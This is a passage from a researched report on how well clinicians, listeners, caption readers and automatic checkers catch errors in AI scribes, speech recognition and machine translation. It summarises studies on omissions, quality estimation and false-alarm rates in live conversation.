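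In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device, and according to Fox and colleagues, the regulator's reasoning depends on that review. Public acceptance seems to depend on review too. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed carers about AI notes in social care. According to slides from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, each of 1,127 carers read about a social worker who either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the summary unchecked. The carers were fairly happy with the AI tool if the social worker checked the summary, and strongly disliked the unchecked version.

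The amount of checking varies widely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI transcription in social work in 2025. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law. Some spent an hour checking a draft, while others skimmed it for a few minutes and pasted it into the record. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) says the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care. An hour of checking would use up some of that time.

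The interviews also revealed false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Christian charity's briefing unrelated to Bedi's study of the same name. The briefing also quotes a garbled phrase, "fishfingers or flies or trees", which readers would easily recognise as a mistake. A false warning about suicide is plausible in a social work file, and it could affect decisions about somebody's care for years.

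These interviews can't establish how common such errors are, because 39 people described their own experience and the researchers didn't audit the records. But "a human checks it" meant different things to different social workers. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, but have very different ideas of how reliable the tools are and what human oversight involves.

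Doctors differ in much the same way. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of the 141 British GPs who used a scribe said they corrected nearly all of their AI-generated documents, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of them or fewer. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Davis doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, because if two-thirds of drafts have no problems, a doctor could read every word and still leave many of them unchanged.

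To find out what reviewers miss, researchers need to know where the errors are. Fox and colleagues collected the published experiments in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. None of them tests doctors signing scribe notes from their own appointments, so these are the nearest substitutes:

| What people reviewed | Reviewers | What they caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted messages to patients, with planted errors | Physicians | About a quarter to a third, for both omissions and factual errors |
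| AI summaries, with the source text alongside | Three clinicians, 75 reviews | 50.4% of omissions |
| Radiology reports with words missing | 12 radiologists | 61.8% on average, ranging from 42% to 92% |
| Medical texts, some with one wrong statement | Two physicians | 81% and 69% of texts correctly judged as right or wrong |

The radiologists had an easier task than someone checking a scribe's notes, because they could detect the gaps from the report alone. The three clinicians had the source text, which a busy doctor may not have or may not open. But doctors who have just seen the patient know things about the case that an outside reviewer can't, so they may catch more errors than the physicians who checked the messages.

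Even a decent catch rate can leave serious errors in patients' records. If about 400 of the Davis drafts contained a serious error and the doctors caught half, around 200 would have gone into the records. If they caught a third, nearly 270 would have. These catch rates come from other studies and may not apply at Davis. But even if every doctor there matched the best radiologist's 92%, which was for an easier task, about 30 serious errors would remain.

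Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of clinical voice technology, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misrecognised words are often easier to see than a language model's fluent mistakes.

### Are omissions harder to spot than inventions?

Doctors are probably more likely to catch an invented detail in a note than a missing one. If a note contains an invented penicillin allergy, the doctor can see it and ask whether the patient said that. If the note leaves out a real allergy, the doctor has to remember it with nothing on the page as a reminder. *For the record* makes this argument, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* uses a main accuracy measure chosen partly for this reason.

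In the experiment on messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which doesn't support the idea that omissions are harder to catch. But this may reflect how poorly they caught factual errors, since they missed at least two-thirds of those as well. It is also a single experiment on short messages, and a missing fact may be harder to notice in a two-page note.

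AI reviewers are much better at detecting added or altered details than omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and tested whether an AI judge with the transcript would give the faulty note a lower score. Guessing would get 50% right. Eight versions of the judge got 79% to 94% right when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times made little difference. The results were similar with a Gemini model as the judge.

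A likely explanation is that "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One system built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of those without. If 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the system would find about 37 of them, miss 113, and wrongly flag about 23 complete ones. This is useful as an extra check, but it can't replace the doctor's own reading.

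### What gets in the way of checking

Memory fades quickly, and doctors often sign notes at the end of a day full of similar appointments. The Davis physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the appointment, and a quarter of the drafts more than 21 hours after. By then a doctor may remember that the patient mentioned a change in medication but not which one. If a fluent draft fills in that detail, the doctor may then remember it the way the draft has it.

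A reviewer could check the note against the recording, if it still exists. Services often delete audio after a set period, which protects the patient's privacy but removes the only full record of what people said. If the clinic keeps the transcript, a reviewer can still find errors that arose in the summary, but not words that the speech recogniser got wrong, because the note will match the transcript.

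Even a reviewer who listens to the recording may miss an error. The Australian phonetician Helen Fraser and others have shown, mainly with unclear police recordings, that people who have read a transcript tend to hear its words in the audio, even when it is wrong. In the steroid example, a reviewer who had just read "You can stop these tablets" might listen to the faint recording and hear "can". The effect should be weaker with a clear recording. Listening before reading would be safer. Few people will do that for a whole consultation, but it is practical for a dose or a single disputed sentence.

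Some AI scribes link each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript or recording behind it, so the doctor can check a claim without searching. This ought to help with the paracetamol dose, since one click would bring up the clinician's instruction. A link might also expose an invented statement if it led to a passage about something else. There is little good evidence on how often doctors click on these links or how many more errors they catch with them. The links don't help doctors find omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the draft to click on.

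### Showing the reviewer what was left out

A tool can highlight passages in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues tested this with three clinicians. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With the highlights, they found 60.3% themselves, and the clinicians and the highlights together covered 79.0%. That gap suggests that the clinicians didn't always act on a highlight. Reviews took no longer with the highlights, but the researchers describe the test as preliminary.

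The software can also highlight too much. To keep the expected share of missed omissions below 15%, it had to highlight 29% of the sentences in a consultation and 66% of those in the records behind a discharge summary. A summary may be of little use to a doctor who still has to read two-thirds of the records.

*OmitEHR* (2026) is more selective and ranks possible omissions so that the reviewer can start with the most likely. Two clinicians reviewed its top ten for each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as real omissions, but both confirmed only 2.8, so they disagreed about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed. Some of what looks like poor detection in these studies may be disagreement about what belongs in a note.

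Every automatic method that Fox and colleagues considered practical misses one kind of omission. Clinical notes repeat information, so a fact can be missing from the place where it matters but still appear elsewhere. For example, a penicillin allergy might be left off the allergy list but mentioned in passing in the patient's history. A doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic may look only at the list. Their fact-checking system flagged none of the 33 test notes with this kind of omission, because the fact was still somewhere in the note.

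## Can the people in the conversation tell when the output is wrong?

The clinicians who checked notes and summaries knew they were looking for errors, and some had the source text in front of them. People in a conversation are busy talking, and each can usually follow only one side of it. In the few experiments that have tested them, people who didn't know the other language mostly couldn't tell a mistranslation from a correct translation. Speakers also rated translations of their own words lower after they found out what the other person had understood.

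### Lost property in a museum

In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. Each visitor saw four written messages in Spanish, one at a time, with English translations. Each message described a place she had been in the museum. The visitor judged whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs showed the place, and rated their confidence in the choice. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

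The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle were wrong. Some visitors got fluency errors, which make the English clumsy but leave enough meaning to choose the right photograph. For example, a message about looking at a string instrument in a display case became "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Others got errors of meaning, some harmless and some misleading. In one misleading case, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right photograph showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of sticky notes.

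What visitors noticed depended on how much Spanish they knew. In this table, "noticed" means that they rated the faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones:

| Visitors' Spanish | Number of visitors | Noticed clumsy English | Noticed errors of meaning | Misleading errors made them choose worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |

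The visitors with no Spanish are the most like people who depend on machine interpreting. Their result is also the strangest, because they missed even the clumsy sentences, which people who spoke only English had spotted when the researchers were preparing the test. Perhaps the visitors assumed that the Spanish was odd too. But only about 21 of them saw each kind of error, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to notice errors. The visitors with some Spanish, a much larger group, could tell when the English was bad but not when the meaning was wrong.

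The kind of error made no significant difference to visitors' confidence in their choices. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without good Spanish relied on the translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they were sure the translations were right. Visitors who got misleading translations were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those whose Spanish was weak. Someone listening to live speech can't make this comparison because there is no text.

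At the end, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again from 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 after clumsy English, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning. The last average was significantly higher than the other two, but the gaps are small. Every group saw some errors, so there is no way to tell how much the errors had reduced willingness.

Still, the pattern is a bad sign for errors that nobody points out. Visitors who had been misled became warier, but only because the researchers told them they had chosen the wrong photograph. A patient who gets the wrong instructions about steroids isn't told about the mistake. The visitors most willing to use the translator again were those whose translations had been wrong without affecting their choice. Clumsy English that hadn't misled anyone put people off at least as much as errors that had misled them.

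The task was written and low-stakes. The researchers asked visitors to judge every translation, which probably made them more alert than people normally are when they use a translation app.

### Judging a translation you can't read

The museum visitors received a translation. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether speakers can judge how well their own words have come across.

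An English speaker read out a request of 40 to 60 words, such as a customer telling a pharmacist that 10 mg of cetirizine every morning is barely helping their allergies and asking for something more effective. One of four AI systems translated the recording into written Portuguese. A native Portuguese speaker read the translation and answered up to ten questions about details such as symptoms, doses and times. Someone fluent in both languages then marked each answer right or wrong and scored the translation from 0 to 100.

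The speaker rated the translation twice, from 1 to 5, on whether they were satisfied with it, trusted it to convey their message and would use it in real life. The first time, they had only their own words and a Portuguese text they couldn't read, much like the doctor in the steroid example. The second time, they also knew how the Portuguese reader had answered the questions and what the bilingual checker thought.

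The researchers collected 1,738 of these judgments on the requests of 174 speakers. They averaged the three ratings into a single usability score and counted 4 or higher as usable:

| Speakers | Score before feedback | Score after feedback | Drop | Usable after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 0.19 | Over 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 0.20 | 49% |
| Native Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 0.40 | 43% |

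(The last drop looks like 0.41 because the scores are rounded.)

All three groups had been too optimistic, though on average not by much. That average could hide large changes in both directions, as the scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from about 0.9 to about 1.2 in every group. Before the feedback, most translations had looked fairly good to the speakers. Afterwards, they distinguished more sharply between good and bad ones. It is unclear what they based their first scores on, but a Portuguese text of about the right length, with the drug's name and "10 mg" in it, looks reassuring.

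The Hindi speakers' scores fell twice as far, probably because they had received worse translations. After allowing for other differences, the bilingual checkers scored translations for white Americans nearly 14 points higher than those for Hindi speakers. Translations for Black Americans scored about 7 points higher than those for Hindi speakers, although the evidence for that gap is weaker. Yet before the feedback, the Hindi speakers had no way to tell that their translations were worse, and they rated them slightly higher than the Black Americans rated theirs.

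The choice of system also made a big difference. With other factors held constant, Mistral's Voxtral and a cascade built from Whisper and the translation model Tower+ scored about 0.7 points higher than the other two systems.

The usable shares are weak evidence about today's products. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and only from English into European Portuguese. The speakers read prepared text in quiet surroundings, which should have made the task easier for the systems. About a fifth of the speakers dropped out before giving their ratings, so 380 of the judgments came from replacements who hadn't made the recordings. The replacements' ratings were almost identical to the original speakers' after the researchers allowed for translation quality and other factors.

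A more basic limit is that nobody had a conversation. The Portuguese readers couldn't frown, ask what the speaker meant or give an answer that made no sense, so the study measures how well speakers can judge a translation without the usual signs of trouble. It also measures what the readers understood, but not whether they suspected something was wrong.

### Why the questions were so informative

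The share of questions that the Portuguese reader answered correctly predicted the speaker's final score better than any other measure. Its correlation with the final score was 0.63, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means there is no relationship. The correlation was 0.56 for the bilingual checker's overall score and between 0.42 and 0.49 for standard automatic metrics such as COMET.

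The difference was greatest among good translations. In the third that the checkers had scored highest, usability rose by about 3.1 points from the worst result on the questions to the best. The equivalent rise was between 0.65 and 1.35 points for the automatic metrics, and only 0.3 for the checker's overall score. This is probably because one wrong dose barely affects an overall score but makes the reader get the question about the dose wrong.

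Part of this result comes from the study's design, because speakers saw the answers just before they gave their final ratings. But as Attanasio and colleagues point out, speakers also saw the checker's overall score, which mattered less to them. The questions were also easy to write because the researchers had the original text and had chosen requests full of checkable facts. Even the translations that speakers rated 4 or higher had an average question score of about 0.91, so readers got roughly one question in eleven wrong.

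### Live calls

Live conversation lets people notice errors in ways that neither experiment allowed, but very few studies have examined it. Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, say that genuine conversations between people with no common language are very rare and hard to collect. They asked volunteers to hold online meetings in different languages and to avoid any language they shared. Whisper large-v3 turned the speech into English text, and a second model translated the English for the other person, who read the translation on screen.

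Annotators then marked the misunderstandings in 14 two-person meetings. They also noted whether the speakers seemed aware of each one, for instance because somebody repeated a remark or asked for clarification. The speakers showed no sign of noticing 42.9% of the 222 misunderstandings. (The total counts some of them twice, because two annotators worked on most of the meetings.)

This figure covers misunderstandings of every kind, so it isn't the share of translation errors that went unnoticed. Errors in translation or transcription caused only 36.5% of the misunderstandings. The others came from delays, technical faults and confusions that happen in any language. The annotators also worked from English versions of the conversations, so they may have missed some misunderstandings.

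In meetings with a Czech speaker, 36.0% of misunderstandings went unrecognised, compared with 52.9% in the others. The researchers suggest that this is because many of the Czech meetings were between a professor and his students, who shared a lot of background knowledge. If so, a doctor and a new patient would probably catch fewer misunderstandings than these volunteers did.

### What people go by

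People who don't know both languages rely on indirect cues, and the evidence is strongest for fluency. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* that people learn to predict a translator's mistakes mainly from errors visible on the surface. This fails when a wrong translation reads smoothly, and it can make people distrust clumsy output that is correct. That may be why the bilingual clinicians in the ear, nose and throat test were wary of the Spanish app, even though it conveyed the meaning about as well as the interpreters did.

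A human interpreter who is unsure may slow down or sound doubtful, which gives listeners a useful cue that a synthetic voice does not. Some products copy the speaker's voice, so a listener might hear a doctor's confident tone in words the doctor never said. It is unclear how far this misleads people, because the museum visitors, the Portuguese readers and the people in the live calls all read their translations rather than hearing them.

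The best cue is whether the reply fits what the first speaker said. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) notes that when a reply doesn't fit, the first speaker can correct the misunderstanding before anybody acts on it. A doctor who asks "How many tablets do you take?" and hears "Since Tuesday" knows at once that something has gone wrong. But a reply that fits is reliable evidence of understanding only if a misunderstanding couldn't have led to the same reply. "Yes" and "okay" are weak evidence because they fit almost anything the listener might have heard.

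People also say "yes" when they haven't understood. In a survey reported in Speech Technology's *Americans Want AI for Live Voice Translation*, 61% of Americans said they had nodded, smiled or pretended to understand because of a language barrier, and 42% had agreed to something they didn't fully understand. Of that 42%, 15% had agreed to a medical instruction or treatment detail. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from a trade magazine's report.

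The software can produce a fitting reply by itself. Some participants in the live calls complained that it displayed short affirmative sentences in response to any sound. Because of delay, people also sometimes answered the last sentence on their screen when the other person had already said something else. An answer to an earlier question can look like an answer to the current one.

An error can also be harder to trace when the replies that follow seem to fit. Abbaschian describes "garden path" misunderstandings, which stay hidden until it is hard to tell where they started. If the patient mentions at her next appointment that she stopped the tablets as soon as she felt better, the doctor will probably conclude that she ignored the advice.

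### People who read captions

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people who read captions are better placed to notice errors than someone who doesn't know the language. They can spot a word that doesn't belong, and many can also lip-read or hear some of the speech. But the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly asked them how good the captions were and didn't test whether they could find errors.

Readers can tell good captions from bad ones overall. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people rated captions with word error rates of 2–5% clearly higher than those with rates of 10–15%, but they may not have known which words were wrong.

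In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), Thompson, Waller and colleagues collected 4,832 ratings of live television clips from 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. When the captions were in time with the sound, ratings fell as the word error rate rose, but this relationship was much weaker for automatic captions (a correlation of −0.39) than for the broadcasters' own captions (−0.69), which were probably mostly human-made. Plausible errors that readers didn't notice could explain the difference. But the automatic captions also varied less in accuracy, which tends to weaken a correlation.

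Viewers also rated how much of each clip they had understood, and their ratings averaged 5.70 out of 7 for clips with automatic captions. Nobody tested them on the content, and a viewer misled by a plausible caption will think they understood it.

People can trust captions that contain many errors. In *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults used live captions in mock consultations with medical students, who wore surgical masks. The participants trusted the captions' accuracy in 26 of 29 consultations, although the word error rate was between 12% and 23%. One said, "I felt confident nothing important was missed." That may have been true, since many word errors are trivial, but the researchers didn't test it. The masks also kept participants from checking the captions against the students' lips.

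Delay weakens the same check. Delaying the automatic television captions by two seconds lowered their average quality rating from 5.20 to 4.81. The broadcasters' captions fell from 5.09 to 3.66 when shown with their original delays, typically 7 to 12 seconds. Hard-of-hearing viewers penalised these long delays most. Several viewers said that delay bothered them more than mistakes did, but viewers can't see many of the mistakes, while everyone can see a delay. A provider that followed these preferences might make captions faster but introduce more errors that nobody complains about.

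How people read may also affect which errors they miss. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (2017) cites a hypothesis that many deaf adults build the meaning of a sentence from its main content words and pass over the rest. If so, a missing "not" would be especially easy to overlook. The hypothesis is old, though, and wouldn't apply to every deaf reader.

Hearing people can compare captions with the sound, and *EvolveCaptions* (2025) describes a system that relies on them to correct errors during a conversation. But people can hear the real words and still hold the software's mistakes against the speaker. For *Lost in Transcription* (2026), Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman showed 207 Americans one-minute clips of talks with the sound on. Each person saw one clip with accurate subtitles and another with real errors from Google Meet. Viewers thought less of the content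 when the subtitles were faulty. They also rated the speaker's clarity and knowledge about half a point lower on a five-point scale, whether the speaker had an American or an Indian accent.

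## Can the system tell when it is wrong?

People who understand only one side of a conversation usually can't spot a plausible error, but the software handles both sides and could in principle warn them. Current methods are good at showing which of two translation systems is better overall, but much worse at picking out a single wrong sentence, which a warning has to do.

### The recogniser's own confidence

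The easiest check uses the probability the recogniser already gives each word. A product could flag the words with low probabilities, but these reflect common word patterns as well as the sound. In the earlier table of invented numbers, the faint recording gave "can" a score of 1.35 and "can't" a score of 0.55. If those were the only candidates, the recogniser would give "can", the wrong word, a probability of 71%. With the clear recording, it would give "can't", the right word, a probability of 75%. A warning threshold high enough to flag the wrong "can" would also flag a great many correct words. And if the language model had rated "can" twenty times as likely as "can't", instead of three times, the wrong word would have had a probability of 94%.

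Hallucinations can look confident because each new word has to fit the ones before it, even when nobody is speaking and the sound gives little evidence for any word. Suppose a recogniser gives "thank" a probability of 30%, then "you" 98%, "for" 90% and "watching" 95%. The average is 78%, although nobody said any of it. Omissions are even harder to detect, because a word that isn't in the transcript has no probability to check.

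A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the words it marks as 90% certain, 90% should be correct. If only 80% are, it is overconfident by 10 points. Developers can measure this gap on recordings with known transcripts and adjust the confidence scores, though a correction worked out on quiet recordings may not hold in a noisy clinic. Even a well-calibrated system can fail to show which sentences are wrong. If it gets 98% of sentences right and reports 98% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone find the other 2%.

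### Second opinions

Another check is to run the same recording twice, or through different models, and look for disagreement. Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's hallucinations this way. The check fails when the models make the same mistake. Four of the five systems in Ding's test translated "march" as the month, so a majority vote would have selected the wrong translation.

*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a test in which several models marked suspected errors in translations involving Arabic dialects. Agreement between the models separated real errors from false alarms with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.74. This means that a randomly chosen real error would have more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen false alarm 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers considered this too weak to use alone. Pooling eleven systems didn't help, because agreement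 can't reveal an error that none of the models marked.

### Checking a translation against the source

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. Some estimators learn from human ratings, and others are general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) points out that different errors need different evidence. A judge can assess grammar, or whether a name stays the same throughout, from the translation alone, but it also needs the source to tell whether the translation kept the meaning.

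WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition for these evaluators. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 of them with human ratings. These are average scores for five of them across 14 language pairs:

| Evaluator | What it uses | Ranking whole systems | Judging single passages |
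|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | The translation and a human translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| GEMBA-v2 | The source and the translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| Sentinel-cand | Only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | The source and the translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| UvA-MT | A translation model's own word probabilities | 0.466 | 0.464 |

The last column shows roughly how often the evaluator's judgement matched a person's on which of two translations of the same passage was better, or whether they were equally good. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking whole translation systems, where its mistakes on individual passages average out. On single passages it did no better than Sentinel-cand, which is not given the source text and so cannot detect that "can" should be "can't".

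The competition also asked evaluators to mark where the errors were. Lavie and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real errors found. The best system averaged 13%, while a second human annotator averaged 47%. These scores are low partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. For English into Chinese and Japanese, the second annotator scored only about 12%.

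The evaluators could miss even disastrous translations. In Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, translation systems sometimes used the wrong dialect, language or script. The second human identified the worst translations with F1 scores of 78% to 98%, while the best automatic evaluator for each language scored 67% to 84%. The automatic scores are generous because the researchers chose each evaluator's cut-off after seeing the answers.

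These evaluators date from 2025, and newer models may do better, but choosing the cut-off remains a problem. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built an evaluator on GPT-5.4 for the 2026 competition. Because the cut-off that worked best on the 2025 data might not suit the new data, they looked for a set-up whose results changed little when the cut-off moved. A hospital could face the same problem with a warning system tuned on news articles.

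### Listening to the original

A text-based estimator needs a transcript, and in a live cascade the only one comes from the recogniser. If the recogniser has turned "can't" into "can", the estimator will pass a faithful Spanish translation of "can". In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how imperfect transcripts affect COMETKiwi, a widely used estimator. With human transcripts, its agreement with human ratings was 34.6 on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 100 is perfect. With Whisper's transcripts, which had a word error rate of 24.4%, it fell to 28.6.

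SpeechQE, from 2024, was an early attempt to solve this by combining Whisper with a language model to judge a translation against the audio itself. *HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) describes a newer audio-based system entered in that year's IWSLT speech translation competition. On English speech translated into German and Chinese, it scored 29.1 on the same kind of scale, compared with 22.7 for SpeechQE. It even slightly beat a version of COMETKiwi that had accurate transcripts, which scored 28.5.

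A score of 29 is still low. Ignoring ties, it means the estimator ordered about 65 of every 100 pairs of translations the way people did, when guessing would get 50. The same estimator scored 96.2 out of 100 for ranking whole systems.

A model that has the audio doesn't necessarily use it. Züfle and colleagues tested estimators on pairs of translations where the right choice depended on information found only in the audio, either the speaker's gender or emphasis and intonation. BLASER, another audio-based estimator, chose correctly 51% to 52% of the time. SpeechQE did worse than chance, although the scoring counted ties as wrong. The researchers' own new models didn't solve the problem. One reason the researchers give is that models tend to ignore the speech and judge only the translation.

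An audio-based estimator might do better with a missing "t" than with intonation, because they are different kinds of clue. But it is hard to train an estimator on small changes. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier created some of their training examples by damaging good translations, for instance by replacing 40% to 60% of the words. They avoided small changes because altering one or two words can change the meaning completely or hardly at all, and they had no automatic way to score the difference.

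### Asking questions about the meaning

AskQE, a method from 2025, checks for changed facts instead of giving one overall score. A language model writes questions about the source and answers them from the source. It then translates the output back, answers the same questions from that, and compares the two sets of answers. For the steroid instruction, one question might be, "Can the patient stop the tablets once she feels better?" The answer would be no from the source and yes from the output, so the doctor would know both that there was an error and what it was.

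This method is automated, but it resembles the questions that Attanasio and colleagues put to their Portuguese readers, which predicted speakers' final ratings better than any overall score did. The questions cover only the source, so they miss anything the translator has added. Translating back can introduce a new error or hide the original one. And if the questions come from a faulty transcript, both answers will be "yes" despite the error.

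### Can a language model grade an interpreter?

*Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT-4o could find the errors that trained evaluators find. It used transcripts of 40 interpretations, in which professionals and trainees interpreted short speeches on everyday topics from English into Polish. Two people marked the errors and settled their differences with a conference interpreter. Before that discussion, the agreement between the two on a sample of 100 sentences was an F1 of 0.86.

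ChatGPT's first attempts were about as good, with an F1 for omissions of 0.72 to 0.90 against the human evaluators, depending on the text. It did much worse when the researchers asked it to repeat the procedure on one text after another. On average it found 40%, 35% and 48% of the omissions in the three speeches, with a range of 0% to 85% for individual interpreters. A customised version found 60% of the errors in its first text but between 2% and 28% in later tests, where it sometimes made up sentences and assessed those.

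In one case, an interpreter replaced specific information about type 2 diabetes with a general remark about being in a risk group. ChatGPT judged that the "health risk is correctly stated".

The researchers did this work in 2025 with a model that is now old. Much of the decline may come from running many texts through the same chat, so starting a new chat for each text might avoid it. ChatGPT also found some errors that the human evaluators had missed, so it could help them. But a live checker would have to make this comparison hundreds of times in a conversation, with nobody watching for when it starts to fail.

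An automatic check could also flag a human interpreter's legitimate choices as errors. Interpreters condense and rephrase, and automatic judges may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the original wording. In Kim and colleagues' test, machine translations that people had corrected ranked first on average, while translations that people had written from scratch ranked around 13th. The researchers can't say whether the translations written from scratch were worse or were marked down for freer wording.

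### Looking for trouble in the conversation

A system could also watch for signs that two people have misunderstood each other, whatever the cause. Čechovič and colleagues tried this on their corpus of calls between people using different languages. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the English text of each two-person meeting and asked it to find the misunderstandings. By the annotators' count, it found 122, missed 137 and raised 36 false alarms. That means 77% of its flags were right, and it found 47% of the misunderstandings. (The paper's abstract gives these percentages the other way round, but the counts support this reading.)

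The count of false alarms is uncertain. In five meetings, one annotator rejected four of Gemini's suggestions and the other rejected none. Gemini also tended to mark one long passage where the annotators had found several separate misunderstandings.

The instructions matter more for silent errors. Gemini's instructions were to look for signs such as somebody checking whether the other person had understood, or a reply on a different topic. The people in the call could notice those signs too. The results don't show how many of the unnoticed misunderstandings Gemini found, and it had the advantage of reading the whole conversation, including what came after each mistake.

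### Why most warnings would be false

Serious errors are a small share of what people say, which makes life hard for any detector. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 segments, of which 20 are seriously wrong. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

correct flags = 20 × 0.80 = 16

false alarms = 980 × 0.10 = 98

The system raises 114 flags, of which only 14% are correct, and it still misses 4 errors. If each of the 1,000 segments takes six seconds, the conversation lasts 100 minutes, with a flag about every 53 seconds and a correct one about every six minutes.

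A flagged segment is seven times as likely as an average one to be seriously wrong, so the flags are useful to someone reviewing a recording afterwards, who can check 114 segments instead of 1,000. In live conversation, though, every false alarm interrupts two people who were understanding each other, and they may soon start to ignore the warnings. For half the flags to mark serious errors, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6%.

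Quoting the detector's accuracy would hide all this. It is right on 898 of the 1,000 segments, or 90%, but a detector that never gave a warning would be right on 98%. WMT (2026) introduced a task of judging whether a translation is free of errors, and chose a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient because one answer is likely to be much more common than the other. On that measure, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This detector would score 0.31, and one that never warned would score 0.

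### Putting doses, names and negations first

A product could give fewer warnings by considering how much harm each error might do:

priority = chance of an error × harm if it is wrong

A 5% chance of a wrong dose would then rank above a 40% chance of a clumsy greeting. In the simplest version, the system gives warnings only for segments that contain a dose, a name, a negation or something equally important. Suppose 165 of the 1,000 segments do, and that these include 15 of the 20 serious errors. If the detector works as well on them as on everything else, the results change like this:

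| | Warnings for all segments | Warnings for critical segments only |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 114 | 27 |
| Correct flags | 16 (14%) | 12 (44%) |
| Serious errors missed | 4 | 8 |

Warnings now come about every four minutes, and nearly half are right. But this change also makes the system miss twice as many serious errors, including all five outside the critical segments.

The system also has to recognise which segments are critical, but an error may remove the word that shows this. If "can't" becomes "can", the text no longer contains a negation, and when CrisperWhisper turned "Eccleshill" into "a cool little", the name disappeared. A list of important words would therefore miss some of the errors it was meant to catch, unless it also included words like "can" that sound almost the same as their opposites.

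### What live use takes away

Most of these tests gave the evaluator more information than a live system has. YiSi-1, the best at judging single passages in 2025, compares each translation with one by a human, which wouldn't be available during a conversation.

Live speech also leaves little time for checking. GEMBA-v2, one of the stronger evaluators in that competition, scores each passage ten times and combines the results. That is practical for a document, but some products start speaking in under two seconds, so a careful check may finish after the listener has heard the mistake.

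A live system must also check unfinished sentences. In the earlier example of the German patient, a checker would correctly pass "I've been taking the tablets since the weekend", because the translation becomes wrong only when the patient says the last two words. Even after the speech ends, software may divide it in the wrong places, and standard estimators are designed for well-divided segments. Züfle and colleagues tested a version of COMET trained to handle badly divided text, and it scored 11.9, compared with 34.6 for COMETKiwi.

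Software designed for text can also mistake ordinary features of speech for errors. In early runs, Kim and colleagues' evaluator flagged "um" and "uh" as translation errors, so they told it to ignore hesitations. That makes sense for a recorded talk, but in the steroid consultation, the patient's drawn-out "Ah..." was the only sign that anything was wrong.

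## Does showing uncertainty help a listener who is not an expert?

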